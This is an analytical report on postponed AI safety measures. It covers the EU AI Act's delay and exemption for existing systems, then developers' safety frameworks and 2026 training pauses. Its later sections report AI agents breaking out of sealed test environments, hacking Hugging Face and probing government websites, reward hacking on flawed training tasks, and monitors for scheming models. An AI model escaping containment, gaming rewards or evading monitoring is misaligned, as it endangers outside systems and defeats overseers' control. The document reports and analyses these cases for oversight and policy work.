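Changing the colors of the program's menus would presumably not count. The answer is less clear if the company retrains the same model on recent job applications, because that could change who gets an interview without changing the program's purpose.

The original Act treats a significant change as essentially the same as a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. An exempt system may never have had a first assessment under the Act, so it could be hard to show what the provider planned. In November 2025 the Commission said it was preparing guidelines on the subject.

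The exemption may also discourage improvements. If the company discovers that its program unfairly ranks older applicants lower, it might have to redesign the program to fix the problem. A redesign would bring the program under the full rules, so the company might prefer a smaller fix or none at all. Stavins found a similar problem with old power plants.

The short life of AI products limits the damage. Many hiring programs probably rely on a language model from another company, and developers replace those models often. When the supplier withdraws a model, the seller of the hiring program will have to switch to another, and a regulator could reasonably treat the switch as a significant change. A simpler program that runs on its own statistical model might last much longer.

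#### How the delay enlarges the exemption

In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Caroli says that a hiring system sold before the deadline "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, calls this provision "a loophole" and warns that companies now have a reason to release their riskiest systems before the rules start. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, expects that some may do so to avoid compliance costs.

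The original Act already exempted existing systems, but the postponement extends the exemption to systems launched during the extra 16 months. Suppose companies launch 30 hiring systems a year, and each stays in use for five years without a significant change. The delay would exempt 40 more systems, which would be used for a combined 200 years without the required protections. If these systems had to comply on 2 December 2027, they would go without the protections for an average of eight months each, or about 27 years in total. In this example, the exemption therefore causes most of the added exposure.

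Lawmakers could have required a retrofit, as they did for other kinds of AI. General-purpose models that were on sale before August 2025 must comply by August 2027, and older image generators had to start marking their output in December 2026. A hiring program that runs on the seller's servers should not be much harder to change. A copy that runs on a private employer's computers might be harder to reach, but so might one that runs on a city government's computers, and the law sets a deadline for government copies.

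The exemption's effects will also be hard to measure. Exempt systems do not have to follow the Act's registration rules, so the EU's public database will not show how many there are. If lawmakers required sellers to register these systems with the date of first sale, researchers could at least see whether launches had surged in the autumn of 2027.

#### Protection in the meantime

Job applicants still have some legal protection. The AI Act's bans, including its restrictions on reading applicants' emotions, apply to old systems as well as new ones, so even exempt programs must follow them. European laws against discrimination and misuse of personal data also apply. But the Commission considers existing law insufficient, partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. An applicant who does not know why a program rejected them will struggle to prove discrimination.

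Companies can also prepare early. The amending law lets them use sensitive information, such as a person's ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, if they follow strict safeguards and other data would not be enough. The Commission runs the AI Pact, a voluntary program that invites companies to meet the Act's main duties before they have to. Both measures help companies that already want to comply but put little pressure on the others.

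### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models started on time in August 2025, although they had no harmonised standards either. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any and was relying on a code of practice instead.

Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. The Commission published it in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Developers that sign it agree to document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright. For the most powerful models, they also agree to assess and reduce severe risks, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon.

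The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group of the most powerful models if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold is only a rough guide to danger, since a more efficient training method can produce a stronger model with fewer operations.

The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. A developer can rely on the code to show that it has met its duties, but only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity.

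Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. The original Act allowed the Commission to make the code generally valid throughout the EU. The 2026 amendment removed this power, on the grounds that a document with limited legal effect did not need formal approval.

The fines started in August 2026, a year after the duties. During that year the law applied to developers, but the Commission could not yet fine them. The delay gave both sides some practice without letting a new group of permanently exempt models build up.

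The code is evidence that a legal duty can start before its standards are ready if regulators provide a good substitute. A similar code may not have worked as well for high-risk systems. Only a few companies develop the most powerful models, and they have large legal and technical teams. The high-risk rules cover hospitals' suppliers, small software firms and makers of exam-scoring programs, whose problems have less in common. Still, the Commission could have tried a code for one use, such as hiring, and started the duties for that use first.

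### The argument over the delay

The Commission and many businesses argue that enforcing the high-risk duties in August 2026 would have been costly and confusing. Without standards or guidance, one country's authority might have accepted a company's tests while another rejected them. A small firm might have paid consultants to guess what the law required, then paid again when the standards were published.

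The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It estimated a larger saving, about €223 million a year, from ending the original Act's requirement that companies make sure their staff understood AI. The final law kept a weaker version of this duty, which requires companies to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI.

Consumer and rights groups argue that these savings will leave the public worse off. The European consumer organization BEUC objected to the delay and to several other parts of the proposal. Civil society groups and trade unions had asked the Commission not to reopen the Act. Euronews (2025) reported that experts and members of the Parliament also regretted the retreat from rules that the EU had adopted only a year earlier.

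The critics won some changes. The Commission had proposed dropping the requirement that companies register a system when they decide for themselves that a listed use is not high-risk. Data protection authorities, doctors and rights groups opposed this, and the final law kept a shorter form of registration, so outsiders can still see which companies have claimed the exception.

The Commission never made a comparable estimate of the protection people would lose. It did not do an impact assessment, because it considered the amendments "technical in nature" and saw no alternatives worth comparing. Yet the Parliament and business groups debated at least two, the trigger and the fixed dates, and a shorter delay or a retrofit deadline for existing systems would also have been possible. The Commission also expected no change in the effect on people's rights because the requirements would stay the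 same, but it overlooked the people whom exempt systems will be used to assess.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many decisions the postponed rules would have covered during the delay, or for how much harm they would have prevented. If they would have covered 50 million decisions about jobs, exams and loans, the estimated saving would be between €1.40 and €4 per decision. The delay would be worthwhile only if the rules would have prevented less harm than that per decision on average.

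The evidence may be uneven partly because of who took part in the discussion. According to an analysis that Soares cites, 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% were with non-governmental organizations. Businesses also know their own compliance costs, while a rejected job applicant may not know that a program was involved in the decision.

#### Raposo's objection

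In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act's main problems are in its design, and that a later date solves none of them and prolongs the uncertainty. The standards are supposed to work for fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so a text that suits one may be almost useless in another. Too few organizations are qualified to assess products under several EU laws at once, and it is unclear how the national and European authorities will divide their work.

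In the article, Raposo argues that the Act demanded too much of high-risk systems from the start, and that complicated rules favor companies with more lawyers and money. Raposo does not call for restoring the original deadline, and praises the new ban on sexual images as an example of lawmakers finding and fixing a specific problem.

This is a strong argument against a delay without a plan, but it probably goes too far in suggesting that the extra time achieves nothing. Governments can use it to set up enforcement agencies, and the standards bodies have published one document since the postponement. The amending law also directs the Commission to request combined standards, so that a manufacturer could follow one set for both the AI Act and the law on its product. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists this among the main changes. Combined standards would address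 one of the design problems that Raposo describes, but only if the standards bodies produce them.

Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry finds the EU's wider deregulation program too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far.

The high-risk duties have never applied to any company, so there is no direct evidence on whether they would prevent unfair hiring or unsafe products. There is also no good evidence on what they would cost. The Commission originally estimated at most €10,000 per company and now says that some compliance costs could be higher. Even after December 2027, simply comparing new systems with exempt ones could mislead, because companies may rush their riskiest products out before the deadline. Researchers would need to record how hiring and exam systems perform now to tell later whether the rules improved them.

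### Timetables in South Korea and the United States

South Korea kept its start date and postponed only the penalties. Its AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026, but the government said it would not fine companies for at least the first year. This resembles the EU's approach to general-purpose models. Companies have to start complying, and officials can learn which rules cause trouble, but an honest mistake in the first months does not lead to a fine. However, a company willing to break the law can ignore the rules until the fines begin.

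In August 2025, Colorado's legislature postponed the duties in its law on high-risk AI from 1 February to 30 June 2026. It did so mainly to give lawmakers another session to revise the law, rather than to finish a missing technical standard. Such a delay gives companies little reason to prepare, because the requirements may change before they apply.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, about a year after the governor signed it. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. These duties can start fairly quickly because they rely mostly on information a careful developer should already have. In Europe, by contrast, a high-risk system may need a formal assessment before it goes on sale.

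The White House has set much shorter deadlines, but they are part of a voluntary accord. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they might use, whereas the EU planned to have the standards first. Hiring auditors first avoids a long wait, and their early work could help improve the standards, but their first reports may be hard to compare.

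A binding federal law would take longer. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. According to the publication Transformer, most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If releases continued at the pace Segreto counted in early 2026, the average leading developer would release about ten models in that time.

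## What AI developers did with measures promised for later

An AI developer can rewrite its own safety framework at any time, without the vote a legislature needs to postpone a safety rule. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest public record of such changes. The company published the first version in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026, with a changelog that gives reasons for many of the changes.

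### The promise to stay one level ahead

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered models with no real potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 covered models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, or that showed early signs of being able to operate on their own. Each level had its own safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause if its models advanced faster than it could prepare safeguards for them.

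The policy left ASL-4 undefined because Anthropic thought such models were still too distant to describe usefully. Anthropic carried the definition forward, promising to write it before training its first ASL-3 model. On paper, this deadline was stricter than European rail law's treatment of open points, under which trains can run for 14 years while the reliability figures stay blank.

Anthropic loosened several triggers before that promise was due. In October 2024, version 2.0 allowed six months between full rounds of testing instead of three, because the faster schedule left teams too little time to improve the tests. It also stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards when a model shows it can copy itself and survive without human help. Instead, it called for further testing and faster preparation of those safeguards.

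In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the promise to define the next level in advance. According to the changelog in version 3.4 (2026), dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels, so defining a whole level at a time would add "unnecessary complexity". Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its full list of capability thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards.

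The reason is plausible, since a model can be excellent at hacking and poor at biology. The same version also completed some of the work promised earlier, by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons program and splitting the threshold for automated AI research in two. But Anthropic had originally promised that the next rules would exist before any model needed them, and it now promises only a review when it is already upgrading. The change came less than two months before Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections, to Claude Opus 4, on 22 May 2025.

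Eight days before that launch, version 2.2 dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was many people getting around a model's filters, which doesn't require stealing the model. That may well be right, but when a company relaxes a standard a week before having to meet it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company corrected a mistake in the standard or failed to meet the original one.

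### What version 3.0 stopped promising

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. It no longer lists safeguards for future levels, an approach Anthropic had come to consider too rigid. It keeps the ASL names only as labels for protections already in use. For stronger models, the policy describes what a developer should be able to argue convincingly, for example that even a well-funded team could not steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it.

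The February edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

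The gap between the two lists is widest on security. If a model could help a team of experts make a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, the policy recommends that developers protect it roughly to level SL4 on a scale from the think tank RAND, enough to withstand most operations by the world's most capable state hackers. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most likely routes to such a weapon, and advise governments on detecting them. A developer could do all of this and still be well short of SL4.

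The general promise to pause is also gone. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- **It has a clear lead.** It will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead.
- **All its close competitors can already make that argument.** It will wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

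In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the list omits the most likely situation, in which a strong competitor has weaker safety measures. He presumes that Anthropic would go ahead in that case if it judged its own safeguards sufficiently better. Another weakness of the second promise is that if every developer promised to match the others only once they were all safe, each could wait for someone else to go first.

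In April 2026, version 3.1 added that Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations too. The company called this mostly a clarification. The addition allows a pause the company was already free to make, and outsiders can't use it to predict one.

One argument for the new version is that the old promise might have been so hard to keep that the company would have broken it or quietly redefined its terms, and that a modest promise the company keeps is more useful to anyone making plans. Version 3.0 also adds disclosure requirements. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report in which it assesses the overall danger of its models, states whether it believes the benefits justify that danger, and discusses any safety goals it missed. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers highly capable models and leaves out important information.

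In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz praises the recommendation that developers guard against insiders, including the chief executive. But Mowshowitz would expect Anthropic to try very hard to do at least what it says everyone should have to do, and doubts that the policy will lead it to do so.

#### A trigger that is hard to define

The most demanding part of the policy applies once AI can automate AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic defined this threshold as a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. It revised the definition in April and again in July.

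The July version has two tests, and meeting either is enough. The first is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost. The second is met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation, in a way that suggests further acceleration.

Suppose that models normally improve ninefold a year, on a measure that combines computing power and efficiency. At double that pace, they would make two years' progress in one and improve 81-fold. If other sources of progress slowed instead, models might improve only threefold a year without AI's help and ninefold with it. AI would then be responsible for half of the progress, but the threshold would not be crossed under the second test. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace gives less cause to expect an explosion, but admits that the threshold "has proven difficult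 to operationalize".

Vague triggers are a particular problem for measures carried into a later standard, because the developer decides both when a trigger has been met and what follows. Version 3.0 introduced some dates, which avoid this problem.

### Scoring the roadmap

The new policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic says these goals are "not hard commitments" but that it will openly grade itself against them. Anthropic (2026) records each change through 19 October 2026 in the roadmap's update log. Its archive page, *Previous goals* (2026), keeps the original wording, so outsiders can check the grades against what the company first promised.

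| Goal | First target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| Choose and begin "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Logged as complete on 2 April |
| First phase of a study of extreme security, including isolated networks | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then mostly met |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Logged as complete on 8 July |
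| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Make checks on Claude's training and behavior more systematic | 1 October 2026 | Met in part, then retired |
| Automated search for jailbreaks that outperforms outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

The clearest success was Anthropic's automated system for finding ways around its filters for biological weapons. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find them, and it compared the two approaches on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It needed one or two days, while the outside testers had weeks or months. Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence in meeting this goal, but met it almost three months early. However, the company designed and judged the comparison itself, and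 the test covered only one kind of misuse.

The moonshot projects explore defenses against the world's best-resourced attackers. One would show how Anthropic's research could run on networks cut off from the internet, and how much this would reduce productivity. Ten days before the first phase was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months to work on ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more good. The reason was sensible, and the company published it before the deadline. In the same entry, Anthropic said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

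By October, Anthropic had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the physical security that the goal also mentioned. The other moonshot project produced a system that checks whether an output came from a particular model, to reveal tampering by an attacker. Anthropic had already begun signing all its internal model traffic and had caught one harmless fault.

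#### Goals that lost their dates

Anthropic finished its report on data retention on time, then decided not to set a new public goal. It said a major project was under way and that internal processes would keep it moving. The project may be going well, but outsiders no longer have a public date to check it against.

The goal for alignment, which means making models reliably behave as their developers intend, had several parts. Anthropic kept Claude's constitution public and made more use of methods that examine a model's internal workings. It also tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than planned. It tried regularly checking its training data against the constitution, but stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic then retired the whole goal and is considering what should replace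 it.

Dropping a useless check is reasonable, but the company's roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment, one of the four areas it is supposed to cover. The remaining promise is to keep the public constitution up to date, and Anthropic had already changed the deadline for doing this in July. The 90 days used to start when the company changed the constitution internally, but now start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. If it changed the text on 1 March and deployed the model on 1 September, the deadline would move from 30 May to 30 November.

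The completed goals also vary in how directly they protect anyone. A report, a policy proposal or a prototype can be worthwhile and still leave the safeguard itself for later. Counting only whether the company met each goal would give the data-retention report the same weight as the improved search for jailbreaks.

#### The dates still pending

None of the remaining targets had come due by early December 2026:

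- **15 December 2026:** a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies.
- **1 January 2027:** a system that investigates attacks with little or no human help, starting with cyberattacks on some products.
- **1 January 2027:** central records of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for suspicious behavior by people or models.
- **15 January 2027:** a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development, or an explanation of why Anthropic decided against publishing one.
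- **1 July 2027:** a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements.

Anthropic's last target, its main security goal, may come too late. It is due in mid-2027, but Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have reached most of its goals by then. The wording of the security goal also lets the company count it as met with some of the improvements unfinished.

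### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 edition set two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It described safeguards for High capability, which had to be ready before release, but left those for Critical capability to be specified later. OpenAI had to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified them. This was a stricter response to an unfinished measure than Anthropic's current policy. The framework also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledged doing so.

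OpenAI had to deal with the missing part in August 2026, when it concluded that a coming model, Astra, might have Critical ability in cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company required its strictest security for all work on Astra and extended its monitoring. Some of Astra's training met the new standard, but many other tasks stayed paused until engineers moved them to safer systems. OpenAI said it would revise the framework but gave no date.

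This was a partial halt in response to a suspected capability, so it does not show what OpenAI would do if it were certain. Because OpenAI had not yet written the standard, it was defining its strictest protections in the same weeks that it first needed them, while a valuable training run depended on the result.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Under the first edition, from May 2024, if a model approached such a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing, to keep the model from reaching the level unprotected. This wording leaves a developer some room to continue instead of pausing.

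A later edition, from February 2025, added the risk that models might deceive their developers. Its first defense against this is automatic monitoring of a model's written reasoning. The framework says only that further measures may be needed for models that can scheme without this monitoring catching them, and that researchers are working on such measures. Google DeepMind may need them fairly soon, because the British government's testers have found that newer models are harder to monitor. The same edition says that the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

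All three developers have left the protections for their most dangerous future models at least partly undefined and have made some of their promises depend on what competitors do. New laws that require developers to publish such frameworks will make the gaps easier to see but will not by themselves fill them.

### When the next model waited

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training until safety work caught up. None of the pauses affected models already on sale.

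| Announced | Developer | What stopped | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Trial-and-error training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | Stronger security and monitoring, and for the largest run more evidence of alignment |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk training tasks for several weeks | A new monitor, and for some tasks a manual review |
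| 25 September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Confidence that additional safeguards are in place |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The first training stage of its next model, from November to January | January, or later if necessary |

#### Pauses after accidents

The first three pauses followed incidents. In July, during an internal test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI already monitored its riskiest training, but not every run in which models could use outside tools. During the pause, it extended monitoring to more of these runs and isolated its test environments more thoroughly. If the new monitor raises an alarm about a serious breach and staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to stop the activity. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored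 models, which may be one reason a developer would postpone it.

Anthropic found that Claude models had reached real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be sealed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied mostly on one layer of defense, the setup of the test environment, when it needed several. Anthropic had largely overlooked these tests in a major security effort that began in April. During a pause in training, it built a monitor that blocks suspicious actions before they take effect. Most of the paused training had resumed by the end of August, but some tasks were still waiting for a review or a better monitor.

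An earlier freeze at Anthropic may be the best example of a company pausing work until a measure was ready. Anthropic trains its models on large numbers of practice tasks, and it was producing these faster than it could check them. Some tasks rewarded cheating or could be solved only by cheating. In April, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month, rebuilt its review process and required each repaired task to pass review again. It found problems in over 10% of the tasks.

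To learn what such tasks can do, the company trained a model on 80 of the flawed ones. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that bad training tasks can cause serious misbehavior. It doesn't show how much harm the freeze prevented, because flawed tasks were concentrated in the experimental model's training. The repair was also incomplete. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

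OpenAI's second pause came in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that it began hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026), from a Beijing business newspaper, describes another incident, on 20 September, in which an agent used a gap in the network filters to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later.

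The monitoring seems to have worked, but the attempt to seal off the environment failed again. OpenAI decided not to restart the training run, even though its reward system already penalized such escapes, and instead planned a new run with more alignment training. This was more expensive than adding another filter, and the choice suggests that the company did not trust a late repair to the existing model.

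#### A delay before any accident

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November was different because no incident had prompted it. Some press accounts are ambiguous about what the company delayed. The headline *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) could suggest a later release, while *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) specifies the start of training.

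The chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he says that the company delayed "the pretraining of our next model", the first stage of training. The release will probably come later as a result, but Anthropic could make up some of the time in the later stages.

The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to Rojas, Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to other projects, including alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will also try waiting 14 days before using it in research on stronger ones.

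Of these cases, this one comes closest to the ideal of holding back a generation of models until its safeguards are ready. Pretraining is a good point to hold back, since some protections, such as removing dangerous texts from the training data, have to be in place before the model learns. But Amodei's passage gives a new month without a test that the improvements must pass, and January is about half a year before the roadmap's main security goal is due. That gap may matter less than it seems, because a model becomes worth stealing only as its training advances.

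Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By Segreto's count, the average leading developer released a model about every eight weeks in early 2026, so the delay is a little shorter than one release cycle. It is much shorter than the time some people think safety research needs. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

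Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects a full halt as infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They disagree partly about how hard alignment is, and six weeks of extra work will not settle that question.

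#### How far the pauses can be trusted

The pauses are evidence that a leading developer can stop valuable training for weeks and stay in business, which weakens the argument that competition makes any voluntary delay impossible. Anthropic paused after removing its general promise to do so, so a company may wait even without a binding rule.

Companies chose the length of each pause and decided when they had done enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the August pause as a positive sign. According to Axios' summary of her view in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety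 standoff* (2026), the important thing is that developers have enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, whether by choice or because they have to.

It is also hard to tell a real delay from an ordinary gap in the schedule. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and be using its computers for later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be risky after such a public statement, because an employee might expose it. Neither had inside evidence. A convincing check would need the company's plans from before the announcement and records of how it used its computing power afterward.

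Outsiders may soon have some of that access. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and by November it had begun working with some of them. The evaluators are supposed to check whether Anthropic follows its safety commitments and to examine both its finished models and how it trains them. This could make future pauses much easier to verify.

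### Outside checks on the companies' claims

Most of this record comes from the companies themselves. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei's admission that, however long Anthropic's reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Outsiders have examined some of the accidents. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in several groups, including Redwood Research. Nolan reports that Redwood thought the models had been trying to get a high score rather than pursuing a longer-term plan. Both companies also said they would work with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, on reviews of their incidents. In September, according to Condon, another evaluator, Transluce, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.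 Outsiders can add to a company's own account of an accident, but reviewing an accident does not check the grades that Anthropic gives itself on its roadmap.

The outside reviews of Risk Reports could go further. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic must show reviewers almost everything it removes from the public version, and reviewers can publish their criticisms. A reviewing organization cannot have a financial interest in the company. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review and approve the choice of reviewer. But Anthropic's own leaders and trustees judge whether a report meets the conditions for a compulsory review.

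METR also read examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and after reading them thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a reason for caution about the roadmap's grades, which also come from Anthropic and have had no comparable review. However, Anthropic let a critic see the unflattering material and publish a judgment on it, which counts in favor of the 2026 policy. The review covered one section of one report, so it provides little evidence about Anthropic's defenses against theft or biological misuse, and none about OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

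Anthropic published its latest Risk Report in August 2026. The reports are scheduled every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027, which could be a month after the delayed training begins.
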